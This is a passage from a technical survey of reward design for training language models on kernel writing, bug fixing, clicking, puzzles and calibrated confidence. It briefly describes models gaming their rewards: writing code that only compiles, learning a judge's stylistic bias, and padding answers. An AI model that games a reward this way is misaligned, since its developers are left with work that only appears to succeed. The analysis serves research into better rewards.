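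These differences change what the model learns from the group. With most of the rewards, the 20-fold kernel raises the average so much that training discourages the 1.2-fold one. Training encourages the 1.2-fold kernel only with the milestones or the S-shaped curve from Tehrani and colleagues. The developer may want training to concentrate on the 20-fold speed-up if it is genuine, but if it is a timing error, most of the update reinforces that error.

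Clipping helps less than it appears to. Clipping at Li, Wang and colleagues' limit lowers the fastest kernel's standardized reward from 1.73 to 1.5, but GRPO then standardizes the rewards again. If both steps use the same group, this raises the reward back to 1.73.

Some of the formulas also rank very slow but correct kernels below wrong ones. Under 1 + log(speed-up), a correct kernel with a speed-up below about 0.37 scores less than zero, and so less than a wrong one. Under Mahmud and colleagues' reward, a correct program with a speed-up of 0.5 gets −0.5, while a wrong program that passes four of five tests gets −0.4. Mahmud and colleagues measure the speed-up of GPU code over a sequential program, so correct kernels this slow may be uncommon.

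Liu and colleagues' squared logarithm is almost flat near a speed-up of 1, so a timing error that turns 1.00 into 1.02 changes the reward by only 0.0003. But a real gain of 20% adds only 0.03 to the reward, which gives little incentive for modest improvements, and these are often the only ones available.

### Why a logarithm helps

Guo and colleagues compared the logarithm with four power functions, in which the reward is the speed-up raised to the power 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The logarithm gave the best results for both correctness and the share of kernels faster than PyTorch.

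Their main training method was not GRPO but DRPO, which handles correctness and speed separately. It raises the probability of correct kernels and lowers that of wrong ones, and uses speed only to divide the weight among the correct ones. Each correct kernel gets a weight proportional to

e^(speed reward ÷ 0.1)

With a logarithmic speed reward, this weight equals the speed-up raised to the tenth power. A kernel that is 1% faster than another gets about 10% more weight, and one that is twice as fast gets 1,024 times as much. Small differences in speed therefore have small effects, whereas GRPO can turn a 1% difference into a full-sized advantage.

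The logarithm also removes the effect of the baseline. A kernel that is 20% faster than another gets 6.2 times as much weight, whether their speed-ups are 1.2 and 1 or 12 and 10. If the formula used the speed-up itself, the ratio would be 7.4 in the first case and about 485 million in the second, so on a task with a slow baseline, nearly all the weight would go to a single kernel.

Guo and colleagues also found that DRPO beat GRPO on every measure after training on the same 20,000 programs. The two methods differ in their whole learning objective, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the treatment of speed contributed.

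### Milestones against the plain speed-up

Dai and colleagues trained Seed1.6, a ByteDance model with 230 billion parameters, on 6,000 synthetic tasks. Working as an agent, the model could compile, test and time its code over up to 150 turns. In one version of the training, they replaced the milestones with a reward equal to the plain speed-up over torch.compile, and gave −1 to wrong kernels. They tested both versions on KernelBench.

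| Result on KernelBench | Plain speed-up | Milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.8% | 98.8% |
| Faster than PyTorch | 90.4% | 98.4% |
| Faster than torch.compile | 60.4% | 96.8% |
| Geometric mean speed-up over PyTorch | 1.70 | 2.60 |
| Geometric mean speed-up over torch.compile | 1.25 | 2.11 |

Rewarding the plain speed-up kept correctness almost as high but produced much slower kernels. The shares of faster kernels favour the milestones, which reward almost exactly the same thing. The geometric means also show a large difference, and they do not have this bias.

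The typical kernel was about twice as fast as torch.compile, even though the milestones give no extra reward once a kernel is 5% faster. This is probably because the techniques needed to clear that margin reliably often gain much more than 5%. Dai and colleagues also reported the fastest correct kernel from each attempt, which could last up to 200 turns in testing.

But the milestones differ from the plain speed-up in more than having fewer values. They limit the effect of outliers, and the 5% margin filters out most timing noise. With the 1.6% timing error estimated earlier for a median of five runs, a kernel exactly as fast as PyTorch would clear the margin about once in a thousand measurements, whereas it would appear faster half the time if there were no margin. The milestones also add a second baseline, which gives the model an easier goal on the way to beating torch.compile.

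Perhaps most importantly, they give every task the same maximum reward, so tasks with huge possible speed-ups cannot dominate the updates. Dai and colleagues used PPO, which compares each reward with a second network's prediction and, unlike GRPO, does not rescale rewards within each group. The plain speed-up reward might therefore have done better with GRPO.

Dai and colleagues did not test a continuous reward with the same protections, such as a capped logarithm scaled to each task, so their results cannot show whether coarseness itself helps. The better scaling is the more plausible explanation, since a threshold by itself only discards information about speed.

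Li, Wang and colleagues found that a model can get much better at writing fast kernels even when its training ignores speed. After an initial round of fine-tuning, they repeatedly sampled kernels from the model, kept the correct ones and trained it on them, which is in effect a pass-or-fail reward. The number of KernelBench tasks with a speed-up above 1.01 rose from 50 to 175 out of 250, probably because many of the correct kernels also happened to be fast. GRPO with speed-up rewards then raised the number to 207. It had a bigger effect on the size of the speed-ups, raising the median from 1.09 to 1.33 and the mean from 1.36 to 2.41. As Dai and colleagues point out, the model was tested on the same tasks it was trained on, so these figures do not show how well it would do on new ones.

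### Should code that only compiles earn a reward?

A correctness gate gives no credit to a kernel that fails only because of a typo. To give partial credit, Baronio and colleagues also rewarded kernels that compiled or ran. The model then focused on these intermediate steps and wrote kernels that compiled but did not necessarily work, so the researchers dropped the extra rewards.

Without it, training with one attempt per task levelled off after 50 steps. Many kernels needed only a small fix but scored zero. The correct ones were rarely fast because the model tended to write safe code rather than try risky optimizations.

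Baronio and colleagues then let the model revise each kernel over several turns. Each version's reward was its own score, plus 0.4 times the next version's, plus 0.16 times the one after that, and so on. Suppose the first version is wrong and the next two have speed-ups of 0.9 and 1.2. Their own scores are 0, 1.2 and 1.5, so the wrong version earns

0 + 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.16 × 1.5 = 0.72

A wrong kernel earns a reward only if it leads to a working one, so its reward depends on whether the model's later attempts show it was worth repairing. This avoids a weakness of test pass rates, which often score a program that needs a new algorithm above one that needs a small repair.

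Baronio and colleagues compared this model with one trained on single attempts. On 100 new tasks, with 16 attempts of eight turns each, both found a correct kernel for 82% of the tasks and one faster than PyTorch for 43%. The mean speed-up of the best kernels was 1.10 for the model trained to revise its work and 0.85 for the other. Counting only the kernels faster than PyTorch would have hidden this difference, although a few large speed-ups may account for much of it.

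Liu and colleagues, at the chip maker AMD, do reward compilation. They trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, to write kernels for AMD's GPUs. By their estimate, about 6% of kernels are correct at the start of such training. With a binary reward and groups of 8, about 61% of groups would then produce no update. They summarize the effects of their design choices as follows:

| Choice | Sensitivity | Reported effect |
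|---|---|---|
| Giving credit for compiling | High | Usable training signal rises from near zero to about 44% |
| Not dividing by the standard deviation | Critical | Typical advantage is about 0.5, instead of about 0.00000001 |
| Setting that credit to 0.2 or 0.4 | Low to medium | The model learns with both, but 0.4 gives more signal early on |
| Capping the speed term | Low | Noisy speed-ups above 15 do less harm late in training |

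This analysis is qualitative and gives no benchmark scores for the alternatives. The second row is also hard to interpret. Dividing by a small standard deviation normally makes advantages larger, so values as small as 0.00000001 probably come from groups whose rewards were nearly identical. Those groups would produce almost no update under either method.

Leaving out the division may nevertheless explain why credit for compiling caused less trouble here than it did for Baronio and colleagues, who used standard GRPO. Suppose half of a group's kernels compile but none is correct. Standard GRPO gives the compiling kernels an advantage of +1, the same as correct kernels would get if the other half of their group failed to compile. Without the division, the compiling kernels get only +0.2, while the correct ones would get +0.7, so the model has a much stronger incentive to write correct code than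 code that merely compiles.

In Liu and colleagues' results on TritonBench-G, a set of 184 kernels, reinforcement learning raised the share that compiled within three tries from 27.7% to 67.9%, and the share that were correct from 10.3% to 33.2%. Among kernels that compiled, the share that were correct rose from 37% to 49%, so the model did not collapse into writing code that only compiles. But kernels that compiled and gave wrong results doubled, from about 17% of the total to 35%. Without a run that left out the compilation reward, we cannot tell whether that reward helped.

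### KernelBench scores in 2026

KernelBench scores depend on the tools a model can use as well as on the model itself. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (October 2026) reported results for Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, writing kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips. The model had several turns in both versions of the test, and in one it could also use code analysis, profiling and a searchable knowledge base about the chips. On single operations, these tools raised the share of correct kernels from 49% to 71%, and the share both correct and faster than the baseline from 19% to 32%. On short sequences of operations, correctness rose from 7% to 34%. On complete networks, the number of correct solutions fell from four out of 50 to two, and neither of those two was faster than the baseline.

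Results on Nvidia GPUs from earlier in the year are much higher. The table gives the share of tasks with a correct kernel faster than ordinary PyTorch, then the share with a correct kernel faster than torch.compile. The first three rows come from Guo and colleagues and the last three from Dai and colleagues.

| Model and method | Single operations | Short sequences | Complete networks |
|---|---|---|---|
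| GPT-5.2, no search | 23% / 23% | 23% / 11% | 18% / 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with search | 41% / 30% | 68% / 42% | 64% / 30% |
| DRTriton, 7 billion parameters, with search | 17% / 12% | 92% / 56% | 54% / 34% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, as an agent | 90% / 72% | 91% / 76% | 76% / 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, as an agent | 88% / 72% | 97% / 69% | 82% / 50% |
| CUDA Agent | 99% / 97% | 100% / 100% | 94% / 90% |

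Guo and colleagues' search splits a program into fragments of up to five operations, has the model write a kernel for each fragment, and keeps the replacement that makes the whole program fastest. The model only has to improve one part, and PyTorch still runs the rest. Without search, Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat PyTorch on only 19% of the short sequences.

The general-purpose models in this table date from late 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. The lower *KernelBench-Verified* results in the first section suggest that high scores on the original benchmark may overstate progress.

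With CUDA Agent close to 100% on most of these measures, the share of faster kernels can hardly show further progress. The milestones have the same limitation when used as a training reward, because a model that beats both baselines on nearly every attempt gets no further signal. A graded speed-up score would still separate a kernel that narrowly beats torch.compile from one that is three times as fast.

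### Graded goals from research papers

Many research problems outside GPU programming also have a score that is the goal, such as the error of a numerical method. *K2-Horizon*, the November 2026 report on a family of open models, describes how the models' developers turned published papers into training tasks of this kind. They began with about 300,000 links between papers and their code. AI agents read the papers, inspected the code and looked for a central idea testable in 5 to 10 minutes without a GPU. Another agent then built a task with a working baseline, a measurable objective and a target score. Each task had easy, medium and hard versions, which gave different amounts of help.

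For an objective where higher is better, the reward is

reward = (new score − baseline) ÷ (target − baseline), limited to between 0 and 1

Before using a task, the developers checked that a reference solution earned a high reward, then had a model attempt the task four times to measure its difficulty.

This reward gives every task the same maximum, as Dai and colleagues' milestones do, but it stays continuous between the baseline and the target. It would have been a useful third option in their experiment. The reward still depends on whether the designer scores speed-up or running time. If the target is to make a program twice as fast, a version that is 1.2 times as fast earns 0.20 when the score is speed-up but 0.33 when it is running time. The reward is also zero for every attempt that fails to beat the baseline, so it cannot distinguish a near miss from a much worse attempt.

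In a simulated research community, AI agents competed or worked together on about 870 of these tasks and on other open problems. The developers used 35,000 records from this simulation, or 0.73 billion tokens, in the stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The records made up only about 0.04% of that stage's 1.9 trillion tokens, so we cannot tell from the models' overall benchmark scores what the graded tasks contributed.

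## Does credit for near misses help outside program testing?

Credit for near misses helps most when a model almost never hits the target exactly and getting closer makes an exact hit more likely. The second condition often holds for distances that a program can measure, such as the gap in pixels between two points. The gain tends to be smaller when the model already succeeds often. Scores from a learned judge are riskier, because small differences between them may reflect the judge's biases rather than the quality of the answers.

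### Similarity to a known fix

Running the tests of real software projects is expensive, and many projects have no ready-made environment to run them in. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, therefore trained a model to fix bugs without running any code. Their evaluator compared the model's patch, meaning its changes to the code, with the patch that a human developer had written. A patch in the wrong format got −1. Any other patch got a similarity score from Python's standard text-matching tool:

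similarity = 2 × (number of matching characters) ÷ (total characters in both texts)

After 1,600 steps of GRPO training, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct fixed 34.8% of the bugs in a test of 500 real bug reports from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, up from 5.4% before training. The model received the files that needed changing and had one attempt at each bug.

Much of that rise came from learning the format. Only 12.2% of the model's patches had the right format before training, compared with 95.6% afterwards. Among correctly formatted patches, the share that fixed the bug fell from 44% to 36%, though the few from before training may have been for easier bugs.

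A second run isolates the effect of similarity better. It kept the penalty for a wrong format but gave 1 only to an exact copy of the developer's patch and 0 to any other patch in the right format. This model learned the format about as well but fixed fewer bugs. Its average reward was still about zero at the end of training, because developers can fix the same bug in many ways and the model almost never reproduced the developer's exact text.

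Exact match is an unusually harsh pass-or-fail rule, since it rejects correct fixes that differ from the reference. The comparison shows that rewarding similarity works better than a rule almost nothing can pass, but not that it would work better than running the project's tests.

Similarity can also rank a wrong patch above a correct one. If the developer wrote `return a + b`, the wrong line `return a - b` scores 0.92, while the correct line `return sum((a, b))` scores 0.67. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage the model from exploring different but equivalent solutions.

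### Distance on a chart

Distance to a point on an image has no such problem with wording. Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, taught a 7-billion-parameter model to use image tools, including one that marks points on a chart. They compared two rewards for marking. The strict one gave 1 if the mark was within 10 pixels of the right place and 0 otherwise. The graded one was

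reward = max(0, 1 − distance ÷ T)

where T, for points, is a quarter of the image's diagonal. On a chart of 512 by 512 pixels, T is 181 pixels, so a mark 60 pixels from its target earns 0.67 under the graded reward and nothing under the strict one. A mark placed at random would land within 10 pixels of a given target about 0.12% of the time.

The model used the marking tool 0.23 times per sample with the strict reward and 0.643 times with the graded reward. But accuracy on the chart benchmark ChartQA-Pro rose only from 37.9% to 39.1%.

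Dong and colleagues trained on these tool rewards first and on correct answers afterwards. In a comparison on ChartQA-Pro, this two-stage training scored 38.8%, while rewarding answers alone scored 37.6% and rewarding tool use and answers together from the start scored 35.9%. For programs, however, Li and colleagues gained almost nothing by starting with test pass rates and then switching to a binary reward.

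The designer also has to decide which misses are harmless. For the zoom tool, Dong and colleagues scored the overlap between the region the model selected and the region it needed. Suppose the model needs a 50 by 50 pixel area and selects a 200 by 200 pixel area that contains it. The standard overlap measure, F1, gives this selection 0.12 because most of the area is unnecessary. Counting unnecessary area at a tenth of its normal weight raises the score to 0.57. That change raised accuracy on the VisualProbe benchmark from 42.9% to 46.3%. Their settings appear to convert the overlap score to pass or fail at a threshold of 0.5, so the gain may have come from a better definition of success rather than finer grading.

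### Clicking on a screen

Graded rewards made almost no difference in *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*, in which Feizi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained models to find the right place to click in a screenshot. They started with models already trained on 700,000 examples, then applied reinforcement learning with RLOO on 10,000 more. Their final reward had six values between −1 and 1, depending on how far the click fell outside the target or how deep inside it.

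To choose the number of values, they trained a preliminary 3-billion-parameter model with several versions:

| Reward values | Average accuracy on three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 2 | 65.1% |
| 4 | 65.2% |
| 6 | 65.2% |
| 8 | 64.8% |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance. About half of the model's remaining errors on the training data were close to the target, so it had plenty of near misses to learn from. But it also hit the target often enough for a binary reward to work.

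Feizi and colleagues also tried a fully continuous reward, 1 minus the distance to the target as a fraction of the greatest possible distance. They found it weaker and less stable than the binary one. The small difference in reward between hits and near misses probably explains this. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels with the target in the middle, the greatest possible distance is about 1,100 pixels. A click that misses by 20 pixels therefore scores 0.98, and a hit scores 1. Under the binary reward, which gave −1 for a miss, the same two clicks differ by 2, more than 100 times as much. RLOO preserves such differences in scale, so the continuous reward reinforced hits only slightly more than near misses.

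### Tiers against continuous distance

The largest gains from grading outside program testing come with a reward that is deliberately coarse. In Sweet Spot Learning, the method that Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) present in *SSL*, the reward is

reward = 1[correct] + 0.2 × tier value

The tier value is one of a few fixed levels between 0 and 1. For clicks, it rises towards the centre of the target, and a click outside the target gets nothing. For puzzles, it depends on how many cells match the solution in each block of the grid, so incomplete solutions also earn credit.

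Wu and colleagues compared tiered rewards with binary and continuous ones. In the table, the screen tasks are four benchmarks for operating websites, desktop programs and phones. The puzzles are Sudoku, mazes and two sets of ARC-AGI problems, in which the model has to infer a rule from example grids.

| Tasks and model size | Binary | Continuous | Tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen tasks, 3 billion parameters | 75.6% | 79.2% | 82.4% |
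| Screen tasks, 7 billion parameters | 82.0% | 83.7% | 85.3% |
| Puzzles, 3 billion parameters | 28.6% | 32.1% | 39.3% |
| Puzzles, 7 billion parameters | 55.6% | 55.8% | 57.6% |

The number of tiers mattered more than it did for Feizi and colleagues. Across short and long screen tasks, results averaged 66.9% with two tiers, 70.5% with four and 69.6% with eight.

Wu and colleagues argue that tiers remove small, uninformative differences while keeping the important ones. But their continuous rewards differ from the tiers in other ways. For screen tasks, they took the continuous reward from another method with its own formula. For puzzles, it counted matching cells, apparently with no extra credit for a complete solution. A Sudoku grid with one wrong cell out of 81 would then score 0.988, and a solved grid would score 1. With tiers, the flawed grid earns at most 0.2 and the solved one up to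 1.2. The tiers may have performed better because they gave a much larger reward for finishing the puzzle. The milestone rewards for GPU code raised the same difficulty, since they changed the reward's scale as well as the number of values it could take.

### Is rare success the explanation?

Near misses should be most valuable when full success is very rare, because a binary reward then gives the model almost nothing to learn from. Suppose a model is trying to mark a target, and its marks scatter around a point 100 pixels away, with a standard deviation of 40 pixels in each direction. If only marks within 10 pixels of the target count as hits, about 0.14% of marks hit, and only 2% of groups of 16 marks contain a hit. If training with a graded reward moves the centre of the scatter to 50 pixels from the target, the hit rate rises tenfold to 1.4%, and 20% of groups contain a hit. Training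 could then switch to a binary reward.

The evidence mostly suggests that credit for near misses helps when full successes are rare. Rewarding similarity to a developer's patch helped when exact copies were extremely rare, whereas extra reward levels for clicks made no difference when correct clicks were already common. Wu and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because they trained a smaller, weaker model and a larger, stronger one on the same puzzles. Tiered rewards raised the smaller model's Sudoku score from 15.5% to 31.0%, but the larger model's only from 44.7% to 45.4%. On mazes, the smaller model gained 16.7 points and the larger one 0.9.

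One exception is the first set of ARC-AGI problems, where the larger model gained 5.4 points and the smaller one 5.0. The smaller model also solved 55.8% of mazes by the end of training with the binary reward, so success was not rare throughout. Rare successes at the start may have slowed its learning, or the graded reward may have helped in some other way.

Partial credit doesn't always help when full success is rare, as Li and colleagues' results with test pass rates showed. A program that passes more tests may still need a different algorithm to pass them all, whereas moving a mark from 100 to 50 pixels from its target halves the remaining distance.

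Graded rewards can also help by distinguishing between successes. Wu and colleagues' tiered reward for clicks gives no credit for near misses, but it teaches the model to aim for the centre by rewarding central hits more than hits near the edge. A binary reward also favours the centre, but only because aiming there produces more hits. For example, if a button is 40 pixels wide and the model's clicks scatter horizontally with a standard deviation of 15 pixels, aiming at the edge hits the button about half the time, while aiming at the centre hits it 82% of the time.

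### Grading answers within a pass-or-fail check

The numerical distance between a wrong answer and the right one is often not a useful score in mathematics. If the right answer is 42, a solution that gives 41 isn't necessarily closer to correct than one that gives 400. One alternative is to use a reward model, a second model trained to predict how good an answer is, to rank the answers that a checking program scores equally.

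Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, do this with a method called HERO. The checker first sorts a group's answers into right and wrong. Within each set, HERO rescales the reward model's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If m is an answer's rescaled score, its reward is

wrong answer: −α + 2αm

right answer: (1 − β) + 2βm

With α and β both set to 0.05, wrong answers get between −0.05 and 0.05 and right ones get between 0.95 and 1.05, so a wrong answer always gets less than a right one, whatever score the reward model gives it.

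Under standard GRPO, the narrow range keeps the reward model's influence small only in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. When every answer in a group is wrong, the reward model alone determines the update, at full strength.

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of 2,000 problems. The first number in each cell below is the average score on four benchmarks with easily checked answers. The second is the average on two benchmarks that GPT-4o graded, because a program can't reliably check their answers.

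| Training problems | Binary check | Reward model alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 58.3% / 57.1% | 56.4% / 54.6% | 62.0% / 66.3% |
| Hard to check | 47.4% / 54.2% | 55.1% / 53.7% | 56.8% / 56.5% |
| Half of each | 56.1% / 58.9% | 55.1% / 54.0% | 58.8% / 64.1% |

HERO did best in every comparison. The reward model alone usually did worse than the binary checker, so a continuous score was not an advantage by itself. The reward model clearly beat the checker only after training on hard-to-check problems, where the checker rejects many correct answers, and then only on the easily checked benchmarks. In a separate test of 750 answers to hard-to-check problems, one version of the checker accepted no wrong answers but recognized only 68.4% of the right ones. The reward model, with a low cut-off, recognized 91.7% of the right answers but also accepted 46.4% of the wrong ones.

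Grading the wrong answers helped more than grading the right ones. On HardVerify-Math (250 problems), the score was 62.2% with no grading, 65.2% when HERO graded only right answers, 68.4% when it graded only wrong ones, and 73.2% when it graded both. Each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so only the gain from grading both is clearly larger than chance. Grading wrong answers may help because groups with no right answer then produce training updates. It may also give credit to correct answers that the checker rejected, but that is less likely here because Tao and colleagues used easily checked training problems.

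HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a weight between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the reward model's scores for that prompt vary more. Removing the weight lowered the HardVerify-Math score from 73.2% to 69.4%. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels any factor applied to the whole group, so the 3.8-point drop is noise unless the training code applies the weight after that division or leaves the division out.

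### Rewarding accurate confidence

A graded reward can also measure something other than closeness to the right answer. Binary rewards treat a lucky guess and a well-founded answer alike, which encourages models to guess confidently. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model state its confidence q, from 0 to 1, along with each answer. They subtracted a penalty called the Brier score, the squared gap between the confidence and the outcome:

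reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. At a confidence of 0.8, a correct answer earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 and a wrong answer earns 0 − 0.64 = −0.64.

If an answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when the stated confidence equals the true probability. If the model is right 60% of the time, stating 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, stating 0.8 gives 0.32, and stating 1 gives 0.20. The remaining term, p², is largest for the answer most likely to be correct, so a model that judges its chances accurately still gets a higher average reward for that answer than for a bad one.

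Some other penalties for poor confidence would give the model an incentive to answer incorrectly on purpose. The logarithmic score, for example, subtracts the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, stated with 50% confidence, then earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certainly wrong, stated with zero confidence, earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded penalty like the Brier score avoids this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

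Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. Accuracy was 62.1% with the confidence reward and 63.0% with a binary reward. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 0.03 with the confidence reward and 0.37 with the binary one. On six other question sets, the confidence reward gave an accuracy of 56.2% and a calibration error of 0.21, compared with 53.9% and 0.46 for the binary reward.

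The model trained with the binary reward had no practice at stating its confidence, so its poor calibration isn't surprising. Training a separate classifier to judge its answers reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA to 0.07, but this requires running a second large model.

The Brier term gives updates even when every answer in a group is wrong, but those updates mainly teach the model to lower its confidence and don't indicate which wrong answer came closest. Making a reward dense in this way is therefore useful if developers want trustworthy confidence estimates, but it helps little with problems the model can't yet solve.

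### When a judge's fine differences are noise

A learned reward model rarely gives two equally good answers the same score. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, for which any singles or doubles champion is an equally correct answer. Skywork V1, a popular reward model, gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. It gave Jack Sock, who didn't win, −18.8. The two correct answers were therefore 18 points apart, while the wrong answer scored 0.5 points higher than Farah.

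The problem remains even if the judge never ranks a worse answer above a better one. Suppose each step in true quality adds 1 to the score, and the judge's irrelevant preferences shift it by anything from −0.5 to 0.5. A better answer always scores higher, but two equally good answers almost never tie. Treating score differences below 0.1 as ties would identify only 19% of the equally good pairs. Rounding every score to the nearest step would remove the irrelevant differences.

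Training on the raw scores can reinforce those preferences, which don't average out as timing errors do. A judge that scores a certain style slightly higher will do so every time, so the model can learn to produce that style. Running the judge again won't expose the error, because it may return the same score.

Small differences in a measured distance can be irrelevant too. A click 3 pixels from the centre of a large button is no more useful than one 5 pixels away. But the 2 pixels are a real difference in position, and the designer knows what an extra pixel means. With a learned score, nobody knows in advance how large a gap between scores must be to reflect a difference in quality.

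Viswanathan and colleagues score each answer several times while randomly switching off parts of the reward model. They use the variation between runs to group answers with similar scores, then give every answer in a group the same reward. On tests of instruction following and mathematics, training on the grouped scores was never significantly worse than training on the raw ones and was often much better. In a simulation that mixed instruction following with an irrelevant reward for style, training on raw scores favored style at the expense of instruction following, which grouping largely preserved.

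Another option is to ask the judge for yes-or-no verdicts instead of a score. In *SAIL-RL* (Shu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), Gemini answers three questions about a model's reasoning: whether it is logically sound, whether its facts are right, and whether the final answer follows from it. The average of the three verdicts multiplies the reward for a correct answer, so good reasoning earns nothing if the answer is wrong. Compared with rewarding answers alone, this raised scores on four reasoning benchmarks by 1.6 to 3.2 points. The comparison shows that checking the reasoning helped, but it doesn't test whether verdicts work better than fine-grained scores.

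For factual accuracy, the choice between a binary and a graded score also changes what the model learns to write. Shu and colleagues' judge gives 0 if it finds any factual contradiction. A graded judge could instead give the share of claims that are true. An answer with one true and one false claim would score 0.5, and adding eight obvious truths would raise it to 0.9 without correcting the error. The binary rule removes this incentive to pad answers, but it penalizes length. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, an answer with 5 claims passes 77% of the time and one with 20 claims passes only 36% of the time. A model trained on that rule alone could learn to write as little as possible.

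## How does a dense score change the choice among samples?

Developers can also use scores without further training, by sampling N outputs, scoring each one and keeping the best. This best-of-N method stops improving once one sample passes a binary evaluator, but with a graded evaluator the best score can keep rising as N grows. Measurement noise, however, makes the chosen sample look better than it is. Barnes proposes a shortcut, picking the correct kernel to which the model assigned the lowest probability, but the evidence for it is weak.

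### What extra samples add

Suppose a model writes a correct kernel half the time. The probability that eight samples include at least one correct kernel is 99.6%, so a ninth sample adds almost nothing if the evaluator only checks correctness. All the passing kernels are tied, so the developer has to pick one arbitrarily. But correct programs can differ considerably in speed. For one programming problem, *SkelDPO* (2026) compared 300 correct programs on the same inputs. Most ran between 1 and 1.5 times as fast as the slowest, and a few ran up to 3 times as fast.

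With a graded score, the gain from extra samples depends on this spread. If the logarithms of the speed-ups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, the best of 4 correct kernels typically runs 1.36 times as fast as the median one. The best of 16 runs 1.70 times as fast, and the best of 64 about twice as fast. Each further gain requires four times as many samples, and the hardware eventually limits the speed. On one KernelBench task, the reference program already calls a highly optimized Nvidia library, and the best of Barnes's 64 kernels only matched its speed.

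A test pass rate reaches its maximum much sooner. Once a program passes every test, no other sample can score higher, so the graded score helps to choose among samples only when every sample fails at least one test.

### Measuring the best of k samples

The measure max@k is the expected best score among k samples. Suppose four kernels score 0, 0, 1.1 and 3.0, and k is 2. The four kernels form six pairs. The best score is 0 in one pair, 1.1 in two pairs and 3.0 in three, so

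max@2 = (0 + 2 × 1.1 + 3 × 3.0) ÷ 6 = 1.87

With a threshold of 1, five of the six pairs contain a pass, so pass@2 is 5/6, or 0.83. If the fastest kernel had a speed-up of 30, max@2 would rise to 15.4 but pass@2 would stay the same.

Listing every group quickly becomes impractical, but sorting the scores from lowest (r₁) to highest (rₙ) gives a shortcut:

max@k = [C(k − 1, k − 1) × r_k + … + C(n − 1, k − 1) × rₙ] ÷ C(n, k)

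Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The score rᵢ is the best in C(i − 1, k − 1) groups, because the other k − 1 members must come from the i − 1 scores below it.

This estimate is unbiased, or correct on average, because every group of k is a random sample of k outputs. The more obvious method of putting the pass rate of 50% into the formula from the first section, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, gives a pass@2 of only 0.75 because it allows a kernel to be paired with itself. Walder and Karkhanis (2025) prove in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* that no unbiased estimate of pass@k exists with fewer than k samples. Bagirov and colleagues drew 256 programs per problem to measure max@128.

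### Training for the best of several

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, which can reinforce the wrong outputs if developers plan to keep only the best. In the earlier example, a safe optimization always gave a speed-up of 1.2 and a risky one sometimes gave 3. If the risky one works in 30% of attempts, it averages 0.9, so ordinary training reinforces the safe one. But the expected best of two risky attempts is 1.53, and the expected best of eight is 2.83, while the safe one stays at 1.2.

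Walder and Karkhanis derived a way to train for max@k directly, and Bagirov and colleagues derived it again by a different route. The update has the same form as the ordinary policy gradient, but a new reward replaces each output's own score:

new reward of output i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × rⱼ ÷ C(n, k)

The weight wᵢⱼ is the number of groups of k that contain output i and in which output j is the best. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest, the weights are

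wᵢᵢ = C(i − 1, k − 1), if i ≥ k

wᵢⱼ = C(j − 2, k − 2), if j > i and j ≥ k

and zero otherwise. Each output thus gets credit for the best score in every group it belongs to, even if another output earned that score.

For the four kernels above and k = 2, the new rewards are 0.68, 0.68, 0.87 and 1.50. The table shows the resulting GRPO advantages.

| k | Each wrong kernel | Speed-up 1.1 | Speed-up 3.0 |
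|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | −0.84 | +0.06 | +1.61 |
| 2 | −0.74 | −0.20 | +1.69 |
| 3 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary training slightly encourages the kernel with a speed-up of 1.1. Training for the best of two discourages it, and training for the best of three treats it the same as a wrong kernel. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) interpret an output's advantage, up to a constant factor, as the expected best score of groups that contain it minus that of groups that don't. Pairs that contain the 1.1 kernel have an average best score of 1.73, while pairs drawn from the other three kernels average 2.0, so replacing the 1.1 kernel with another sample would raise the best score on average. When the group size k equals the number of samples, there is only one group, so every output gets the same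 credit and the update vanishes.

Bagirov and colleagues tested this objective with groups of eight programs, scoring each program by the fraction of tests it passed. Because they reused each batch of samples for several updates, they also adjusted the weights for small changes in the model's probabilities since it wrote the programs. On MBPP, max@128 reached 71.0%, 3.7 points above the next-best method designed for best-of-N and 9.1 points above the untrained model. Most of the gain came from complete solutions, since pass@128 was also 3.6 points above the next-best method's. On CodeContests and LiveCodeBench, where ordinary training had lowered pass@128, the new objective raised it by 1.2 and 1.4 points.

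The new objective's advantage over ordinary GRPO was smaller. When GRPO also reused each batch three times, its max@128 was 70.1% on CodeContests and 60.8% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 71.8% and 61.6% for the new objective. With four passes through the training problems instead of one, ordinary GRPO reached 62.7% on LiveCodeBench.

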